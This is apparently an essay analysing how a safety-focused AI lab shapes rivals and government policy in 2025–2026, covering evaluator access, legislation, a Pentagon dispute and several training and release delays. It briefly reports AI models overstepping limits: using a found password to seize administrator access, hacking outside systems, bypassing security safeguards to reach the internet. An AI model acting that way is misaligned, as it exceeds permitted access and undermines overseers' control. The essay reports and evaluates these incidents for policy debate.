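Evaluators sometimes spread a practice from a willing lab to its rivals. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible, and gave METR an unredacted version to review. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) in October. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a wider exercise.

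For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each of four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and explained how it used and monitored AI internally. The companies could decide which non-public information METR disclosed. METR designed the exercise to assess whole companies at regular intervals instead of waiting for each new model. Anthropic's example may have helped by showing that a company could go through such a review without serious harm. But METR could invite four competitors to share secrets with the same assessor, and none of the four could easily have arranged that themselves.

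Embedded evaluation is the best evidence that frontier status matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that others had already argued that testing only the finished model is not enough. A model might misbehave while a company uses it internally, long before release, and much of the danger depends on how well the company monitors it. Academic researchers made a related case for deeper access in January 2024, and a year later METR wrote about the dangers models pose before release. Neither got the employee-like access that Anthropic granted in October 2026.

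OpenAI made a matching promise within a day of Amodei's pledge. But the pledge came two months after the Hugging Face break-in, which had already strengthened the outsiders' argument, so comparing his results with theirs somewhat overstates his influence. Outsiders seem able to invent a practice and spread it among companies that are willing to cooperate. Unlike them, a frontier lab can adopt an uncomfortable practice itself and leave its closest rivals with less excuse for refusing. OpenAI could have put the same pressure on Anthropic, and Google on both. A lab needs to be a respected competitor to do this, but it doesn't need to be in first place.

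### Pulling rivals towards a low standard

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing not only to the top on safety but also to build superintelligence, in order to influence how others build it, and that this leads rivals to run both races. He thinks Anthropic's "top" is still "woefully inadequate", so getting rivals to match it would help little, while the added speed leaves everyone less time. He also points out that Amodei admits a company can race to the top from second or joint first place, though Amodei thinks the pull on rivals is weaker from there.

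The strength of the objection depends on how much risk the copied practices remove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe would be 20 percent without Anthropic, and that the faster race raises it to 24 percent. If practices copied from Anthropic then remove a tenth of the risk, 21.6 percent remains and the world is worse off. Removing a sixth would bring the risk back to 20 percent, and removing half would cut it to 12 percent, leaving the world much safer. Amodei believes that careful work can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems but doubts that this will hold for much more powerful ones.

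Amodei's essay predates Mowshowitz's criticism, so it responds only indirectly. Amodei grants that leading speeds up the field, and says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead to act on its mission. Mowshowitz considers that record mixed, because the company sometimes makes a sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. Amodei also doesn't want to rely on imitation alone, so he calls for a law that would require embedded evaluators and limit the speed of development at every frontier company, with states free to demand more. If he is right that the voluntary standard now needs legal backing, a frontier lab's influence on governments matters more than its influence on rivals.

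## What frontier status has won in government

Amodei's case for legislation assumes that a lab can change what governments do. Anthropic has made enough requests to governments since 2023 to test this assumption by comparing what it won with what universities and campaign groups won without a frontier model.

### Pledges and testimony in 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. CMSWire's *Biden Bags Big Seven* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have internal and external testers look for dangerous flaws in their models, to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to guard unreleased models. A company didn't have to be near the frontier to take part. Amazon had no leading model of its own, and Inflection was a start-up that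 lost most of its staff to Microsoft within a year.

Four days later Amodei testified to a Senate subcommittee. He warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks, and he asked for mandatory testing of powerful models, a more secure supply chain and funding for better ways to measure risk. The other two witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, were university researchers without a frontier model.

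Congress passed no law on testing AI models. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Anthropic's presence at the frontier may have played a part in the order, but Trump revoked it about fifteen months later, when he returned to office in January 2025.

### California and other states

The states have passed more law, and campaign groups did much of the work. In 2024 the California senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down. Its co-sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, the youth-led group Encode, and another advocacy organisation, none of which had a frontier model.

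In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener narrowed it by dropping a proposed state regulator and most penalties for poor precautions that had not yet caused harm. He accepted much of this, and in August the company told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it in September.

Anthropic's standing therefore changed the bill's text, mostly by weakening it, but not the outcome. The other frontier labs had just as much standing and used it against the bill. Amodei defended the company's caution in June 2026, writing that any law drafted in 2023 or 2024 ran a high risk of creating pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers, so Anthropic settled on transparency as the right goal for the time.

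Wiener's next bill, SB 53, largely had that goal. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, the bill required large developers to publish their safety policies, disclose risk analyses, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, and Newsom signed it later that month. In his reply to Calvin, which Zvi reprints, Amodei said that Anthropic had "played a key role" and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

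His claim is plausible, because a frontier company's support made it harder for others to call the rules unworkable. But Encode had co-sponsored this bill too, and the leading companies already published most of what it required. Amodei also credits Anthropic with helping to pass similar laws in New York and Illinois.

Anthropic took a political risk in June 2025 by opposing a Republican proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei called the ban "too blunt" and asked for a federal transparency standard instead (CNA, *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). State attorneys general from both parties also opposed the ban. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, a margin too wide for any single opponent to have been decisive, and did not adopt the standard Amodei wanted.

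### The break with the Department of War

Before the two fell out in February 2026, Anthropic had an unusually strong position with the American military, including access that a campaign group could not have gained. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks, where officials used them for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

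The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. Amodei argued that the law already lets agencies buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble these into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to the weapons because he considered current models too unreliable. He wrote that he had offered to work with the department on improving them, and that it had not accepted.

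Fortune (2026) reported that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in either use. The practical disagreement was therefore about who sets the limits. Anthropic wanted them in the contract, and the department wanted to decide for itself within the law.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum on 24 February. By Amodei's account, the department threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", a finding that lets the department bar a supplier's products from its contracts. It also threatened to force the removal of the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Amodei pointed out that the department was treating Claude as a danger in the first threat and as indispensable in the second. He refused on 26 February.

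The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth announced the designation, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said this agreement also limited surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, noted that even OpenAI had later called the deal confusing. He also apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post and offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost while it changed providers.

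The military still needed Claude for a time. CNBC reported that it used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks had failed. But Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI all had Pentagon contracts, which limited what Anthropic could demand. If, to use invented numbers, Claude was worth 100 to the department and the next best model 95, refusing Anthropic's terms would lose the department only 5, plus the trouble of switching. A longer lead would have increased that loss, but it would also have given the department more reason to compel the company, since a government is unlikely to let go of a supplier it can't replace.

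Anthropic sued, and the courts split because the department had relied on two laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first concerns the danger that an "adversary" will compromise a military system. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the department had used it unlawfully, and she issued a permanent injunction. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that she found officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government.

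The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law, 2–1. The majority held that the department did not have to show hostile intent, and that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company couldn't access the model after delivery. It also concluded that the order was a response only to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that openly enforcing restrictions was not the kind of risk the law meant.

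The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and a claim that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). That claim conflicts with Amodei's statement in February that the company had never objected to particular military operations. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals.

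Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December. Until it does, the department can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, while Lin's injunction blocks the other designation.

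For a safety-focused lab, the majority's reasoning matters more than the lost contracts. Restrictions built into a model are a large part of what such a lab offers, and the court accepted them as a reason to exclude it. A lab's warnings about AI can also be used against it in court. A think tank aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's statements about the dangers of frontier models when it urged the court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

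Defenders of the frontier strategy can answer that Anthropic kept its two limits and survived. Amodei said in March that the designation left the vast majority of customers unaffected, and in November the company went public at a value of almost $2 trillion. A small lab that depended on defence contracts would have found it very hard to refuse. But the company did not get the terms it wanted, and the department turned to Anthropic's closest rivals instead.

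The government could also affect the company in other ways. On 12 June export-control restrictions cut off access to two Anthropic models. Officials lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Unlike a campaign group that lobbies the same officials, Anthropic depends on such decisions for its right to sell.

### Asking for brakes

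That same month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block the release of models that pose unacceptable risks. He compared frontier models to airliners, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, outside evaluators would test the largest models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", an understandable concern after the events of February.

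An accompanying framework would apply only to the largest developers, those that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Each would publish a risk report at least every six months.

Amodei says that blocking releases was at or beyond the edge of acceptable debate in June and that opinion has moved since. That summer, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt dangerous deployments. Senators from both parties drafted a separate bill. Anthropic may have made such ideas more respectable, and its Mythos model gave officials a concrete danger to discuss. But Trahan and Obernolte didn't need a frontier model to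 write their bill, which by most accounts went further than the one Anthropic circulated afterwards.

In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for embedded evaluators, for governments and industry to manage the pace of AI together, and for coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls. On 23 September he and Altman briefed the UN Security Council, the Associated Press reported. Yoshua Bengio, who did not run a lab, had briefed the Council a year earlier, and such briefings are not binding.

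Trump's response was mostly hostile. He had called claims about AI risk a "hoax", and he dismissed calls to slow development as "negative forces", according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to US Congress*. On 29 September he promised not to "stifle" the technology, but that afternoon he signed the White House accord with Amodei and five other executives. Basu reports that the accord leaves room for later laws, though Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were already "accepting responsibility".

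The administration's position changed most on outside auditing. Eastland (2026) writes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials had distrusted the groups best able to audit AI because of their links to effective altruism, whose supporters generally favour slowing AI down. She connects the shift to public anxiety before the November elections, after OpenAI's agents had hacked outside systems and former employees had issued warnings. More than seven in ten voters told pollsters they preferred candidates who backed stricter rules.

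The motive for change was probably political, and the companies supplied a measure that Trump could accept quickly, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators. Few outsiders could have had this influence so fast, but it is limited, because the accord has no legal force and none of its listed steps restricts the speed of development. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* finds that the commitments go little further than what frontier companies had already promised.

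According to the same newsletter, a clause under which the signatories will meet regularly to set safety standards could matter more. Amodei had said that companies would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law to discuss slowing down together, and a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. If the clause serves as a waiver, it would remove one obstacle to the coordination he wants, but it would not make any company slow down.

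Officials followed up on 3 December, and the companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The deadlines make the accord more than ceremonial, though the companies face no penalty for missing them.

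Executives from Amazon, Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the September meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. All the guests the article names ran or represented technology companies, so a safety nonprofit would probably not have been invited.

Amodei's request for coordination with China fared a little better. The White House agreed with Beijing on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which he applauded. But it announced the hotline during a state visit less than two weeks after his essay, and governments usually start preparing such agreements earlier than that.

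### The draft bill and the charge of capture

In October Politico obtained a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a dangerous model, and could do so only over an imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that no other agency could intervene, and that developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the findings.

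The bill would also have overridden ("preempted") state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Much of SB 53 covers those subjects, so Anthropic was offering to replace part of the state legislation it had helped to pass. Calvin also thought that some of the wording would prevent states from blocking dangerous AI systems, and that the bar for federal action was "enormously high".

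Critics saw regulatory capture, with Anthropic using its access to shape rules in its own favour. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, argued that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared weak enforcement against everyone. He wasn't sure the bill was better than no law. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

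Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, was more generous. He called the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had offered, and he preferred its rules on auditors to those in the FRONTIER Act. He thought the bill was weaker on emergency shutdowns and on regulators' power to write detailed rules. But he understood why someone who took safety seriously might limit those powers, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse them.

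The events of February make this more than a hypothetical worry, and they also show why capture is difficult to diagnose here. A clause that sends every shutdown to a judge protects Anthropic from a vindictive official, but it also protects a reckless lab from a conscientious official. Anthropic's experience with government gives it a good reason to want the clause, but the clause also serves its commercial interest.

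Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended the bill as a discussion draft whose language the company would revise. He said that federal law should override state law only where it set a stronger standard, and that some members of Congress would not pass a bill without preemption. Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulating a bill is stating what it wants, and that Anthropic had shown it would accept a compromise by opening with one.

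Calvin also raised a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outside organisations during tests. Anthropic wrote that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence that the model had bad goals, then later walked this back. Officials listen to a frontier lab partly because it knows things about its models that they can't check, so a self-serving explanation from the lab does more harm than one from an outsider. Amodei admitted, about both the letter and the draft bill, that the company could have handled some matters better, but he held that its sacrifices for safety far outweighed Calvin's list.

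Anthropic's federal position changed considerably over six months.

| | June framework | October draft bill | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a model | The government, after an outside assessment | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Regulators, under set procedures |
| Grounds | Unacceptable risk in any of four areas | Imminent danger above the damage or casualty threshold, in three areas | Risks society can't accept, or safeguards too weak for the model's abilities |
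| State laws | States keep full authority unless a strong federal law exists | Federal law overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incidents | Federal law is a minimum, and states can go further in most areas |
| Speed limit | None | None | 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help improve its successors |

Amodei published the five November principles on the 30th, in the essay where he also announced a delay to training Anthropic's next model. They are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and safety standards that rise with a model's abilities. Risk assessments would take place before training, internal use and release, and regulators could lengthen the waiting period, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei also said that complying with the law should not protect a company from being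 sued for carelessness.

On preemption, the essay comes close to what the critics had demanded, and Mowshowitz strongly agreed with it on both state law and liability. In October, Cimino had promised a revision and said the ideas about pacing were too new to turn into a bill. Still, people without a frontier model objected in public, and the lab moved towards their position within weeks. The clearest influence in this case was that of outsiders on the lab.

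Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want much more. Their bill would ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and Casar answered Amodei's essay with "Laws are better", Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports. Democrats will control the next Congress, which may improve the chances of a federal law, but Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out that Trump could veto it.

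## Whether a lab can and will hold back when it matters

Without a law that limits speed, frontier AI development slows only when the companies at the frontier decide to slow it. A safety-focused lab exercises its option by making that decision, which requires a lead it can give up and the will to give it up. Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model or stopped some training several times in 2026, which gives some evidence on whether labs have either.

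### The leads there are to spend

Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A lab that holds back alone will fall behind if it does so for longer than its lead over the nearest rival, and in November 2026 Anthropic's newest model and OpenAI's were almost level.

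ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Chinese labs are about six to seven months behind US labs. The estimate rests mainly on work by the research group Epoch AI, which dates models by their public release. US companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly, so the newsletter's writer would add about two months to the American lead.

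The gap can also differ for a particular dangerous skill. In October 2026, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched its own Mythos model at exploiting software flaws, as Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility*. Anthropic had had Mythos-class models since February, so its lead in this skill lasted at most about eight months, or about four counting from their general release in June.

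Chinese labs stay close to the top US labs partly by copying. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the top US labs have about sixteen times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese labs recover about half of this lead through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. ChinaTalk calls the wider practice "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind a leader. It includes buying older training data cheaply and adopting methods that others have already proved.

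If followers depend on copying, a leader that slows down also slows them. Suppose copying gives Chinese labs six months of progress, and US labs hold each new model back for an extra six months before release. The Chinese labs then have nothing newer to copy during that time, and the real gap may hardly change. Holding models back gives US labs more time to test a finished model, but it doesn't delay the next one, because work inside the companies continues. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research would slow that work. ChinaTalk expects such limits to use up a chunk of the American lead, but not all of it.

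This is much less encouraging for a single lab than for a country. OpenAI and Google have enough computing power and talent to advance without Anthropic's help, so they have little reason to slow down if Anthropic does so alone. Each month of slowing down would shorten Anthropic's lead by close to a month, and that lead is already short.

### How much time safety work needs

In September, Amodei asked for more time to understand AI systems before they become much more powerful. Ball (2026) gives the length of time in the title of her commentary, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Even one extra year is four times as long as a three-month lead. The American lead over China would cover one year only at the top of Amodei's range, and even then it would not cover two.

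Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that a slowdown of a year or two is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years. No country has a lead that long, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the US is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the US could without losing.

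Their disagreement is about how hard the remaining problems are. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If safety mainly requires a company to care about it and run its operations well, he thinks Anthropic could succeed after fixing some operational shortcomings. If the problems go well beyond that, "things look rather grim for everyone". A lead of a few months is valuable in the first case because a lab could use it to close known gaps, but in the second case the lab would still lack the basic science when the lead ran out.

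A short lead might still be useful even on Lifland's view. If a lab found deception in a particular model, three months could be enough to study it and show the results to governments. The lab would then be using its lead to get others to stop, which takes much less time than solving the problem.

### Four occasions when Anthropic held back

Anthropic's clearest sacrifice was delaying the general release of its Mythos-class models. According to Constantin, the company first had them in February 2026 but gave access only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. It released them generally in June, after strengthening its safeguards against hacking. Amodei wrote in his reply to Calvin that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

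This is the closest thing so far to the decisive moment that supporters of the strategy describe. Anthropic had a dangerous model before anyone else, recognised the danger, and accepted a loss while defenders got a head start. But according to Tech Trenches, a blog by a software developer sceptical of Anthropic, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day the company announced it in April. The estimate of Anthropic's loss is also Amodei's own. A company can keep using a model internally while its customers wait, so Anthropic may have given up more of its commercial lead than of its technical lead.

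Anthropic next held back after an accident. In late July, it reported that its models had reached outside computer systems during security tests, and then paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In one test, an early version of a model pursued an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to someone else's system. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the models' sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic blamed a testing environment mistakenly left connected to the internet, and found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight.

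During the pause, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Criteria like these are better than a fixed end date because a team can't wait them out. But Anthropic set them itself and decided when its teams had met them.

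On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. He said the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Anyone who stole the weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, could run a copy. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

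Anthropic used the time to move more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects. It also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei called the setbacks "costly delays" (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

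At the same time, Anthropic adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

### How much delay these steps buy

Six weeks could be nearly half of a three-month lead, which is why Amodei called the delay "very substantial". Lifland instead estimated how far the pretraining delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities. His group's model gives a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Pretraining is one stage of development, and the company's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, so the run that begins in January will use better methods than it would have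 in November.

His estimates for the waiting periods are larger:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout the rapid stage of progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. The second row generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. The effect builds up because each model starts helping with research later, which slows the work on the next one. A small rule kept for years can therefore slow a company more than a longer one-time delay.

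The figure of two to three days doesn't capture everything the delay was for. Anthropic wanted the next model to be better aligned and harder to steal, and six weeks of work by more than 100 extra people could achieve some of that even if the model's abilities arrive almost on schedule. But part of the argument for having a lead at a decisive moment is that it can give the world more time. Lifland's figures suggest that a delay can set a lab back significantly against its rivals and still give the world very little extra time.

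### What rivals did meanwhile

Anthropic disclosed its pretraining delay in a regulatory filing on 26 October, and there is no sign that this slowed Google. According to Freedom Bunker, Google launched four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, when it released Gemini 4 Neon and claimed first place on an index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

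OpenAI held back more often than Google, usually after something had gone wrong. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, as it announced on 18 August. In September it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

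| Company and action | Dates in 2026 | Reason the company or press gave | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no general release of Mythos-class models | February to June | Weak safeguards against hacking | General release |
| Anthropic: pause in some training | Several weeks in summer | Models reached outside systems in tests | Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
| OpenAI: pause in some reinforcement learning | Two weeks in August | Attack on Hugging Face | GPT-6 Astra from 3 September |
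| OpenAI: delay in training its most powerful models | From September | A model reached the internet | GPT-6.2 Astra by November |
| OpenAI: no release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Unreliable behaviour in tests | GPT-6.2 Astra by November |
| Anthropic: delay in pretraining | November to January or later | Security of weights, alignment | Pretraining, if Anthropic is satisfied |

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra resembles what a safety-focused lab promises to do. Internal tests showed a problem, and the company gave up a planned release before any public harm. It had a newer model by November, so the loss was probably modest.

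OpenAI's record matters for judging Anthropic's. If a rival that emphasizes safety less also delays models when tests go badly, the safety-focused lab adds only the difference in caution between them. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought that OpenAI had slowed about as much as Anthropic that autumn. Anthropic can still point out that its November delay came without an accident. Acting before anything goes wrong is harder, and with a very powerful system there may be no safe accident to learn from. A defender could also argue that OpenAI was more careful because Anthropic was watching and competing for the same staff, but the incidents alone would explain OpenAI's pauses.

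On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published an essay proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. According to Tech Trenches, they said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other frontier labs to make the same commitment. They set no numerical threshold, timeline or means of enforcement.

### A promise that depends on having a lead

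Anthropic's policy no longer required the November delay. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause whenever safeguards fell behind, almost regardless of what competitors did. Under version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, it promises to wait only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which quotes Axios.

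Under version 3, if Anthropic was ahead of careless rivals, it would delay as needed until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it lost its lead. If rivals had strong safeguards, Anthropic would aim at least to match them. Anthropic made no promise to stop if a careless rival was close behind. It also said what it thought the whole industry should be required to do, and accepted that it might not meet that standard acting alone.

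Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the world could end up less safe. This argument is reasonable, because a lead gives a lab time to pause, and a lab without one would be overtaken if it stopped. A weaker promise that a company would keep may also be worth more than a strict one that it would drop under pressure.

But in the race models, the danger is greatest when the leaders are closest, which is when this promise lapses. If a lab were equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind its rival to three months ahead, it would lead by two months or more only a sixth of the time. The promise would do nothing the rest of the time, including when both labs are cutting corners to get ahead.

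The condition also depends on what Anthropic believes about its lead. The policy doesn't quantify "significant", and a lab can't see its rivals' unreleased models. If two equally advanced labs each suspect that the other has a better unreleased model, both can honestly conclude that they have no significant lead, and both will continue. A company under commercial pressure is also more likely to notice evidence that a rival is close than evidence that it isn't.

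A reader's calculation in a comment on StanislavKrym's post shows why the condition may be hard to escape even for people who take the danger seriously. If things go right 80 percent of the time when Anthropic builds the most powerful AI and 60 percent of the time when someone else does, Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone. The same reasoning works with 30 and 20 percent, or with 3 and 2, so no level of danger makes a lab stop as long as it thinks it is safer than the next one. Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI proved impossible is an exception, but it would take effect only when the chance of success was about zero.

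Like Tan's "saviour premium", the reasoning assumes that the rival will go ahead anyway. A slowdown binding every lab would prevent that. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from the company's filing that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if other labs don't, but wants any wider slowdown to cover the whole industry.

The November delay is therefore better evidence of willingness than the policy is. Anthropic delayed pretraining when its lead over OpenAI was small or absent and no rule required it to. That suggests its leaders will sometimes go beyond the written promise. But the delay rested on their judgment at the time, and outsiders can't count on the same judgment later.

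### Who could order a delay, and who could stop one

Anthropic's structure gives its leaders unusual freedom to hold back. Like OpenAI, it is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, states that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that pursuing this purpose could lead the company to delay or abandon opportunities, even at a near-term cost to shareholders.

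That makes it hard for investors to sue successfully over a delay. But the directors decide how much safety should count, so they could defend releasing a risky model in the same way. Delaware law also lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue over the balance, so most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm could not sue.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to protect Anthropic's public purpose. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and it can elect and remove a majority of the directors. That majority could replace the chief executive, though the trust cannot dismiss him directly. Version 3 of the scaling policy added a requirement that both the board and the trust approve the risk report if Anthropic wants to go ahead with a model largely because rivals' models are just as dangerous.

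The founders hold the rest of the power. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a company they control owns a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and each of the seven has one vote on how to use it. They can't elect the trust's directors with this share, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good body for governing a company, but not one designed for AI safety.

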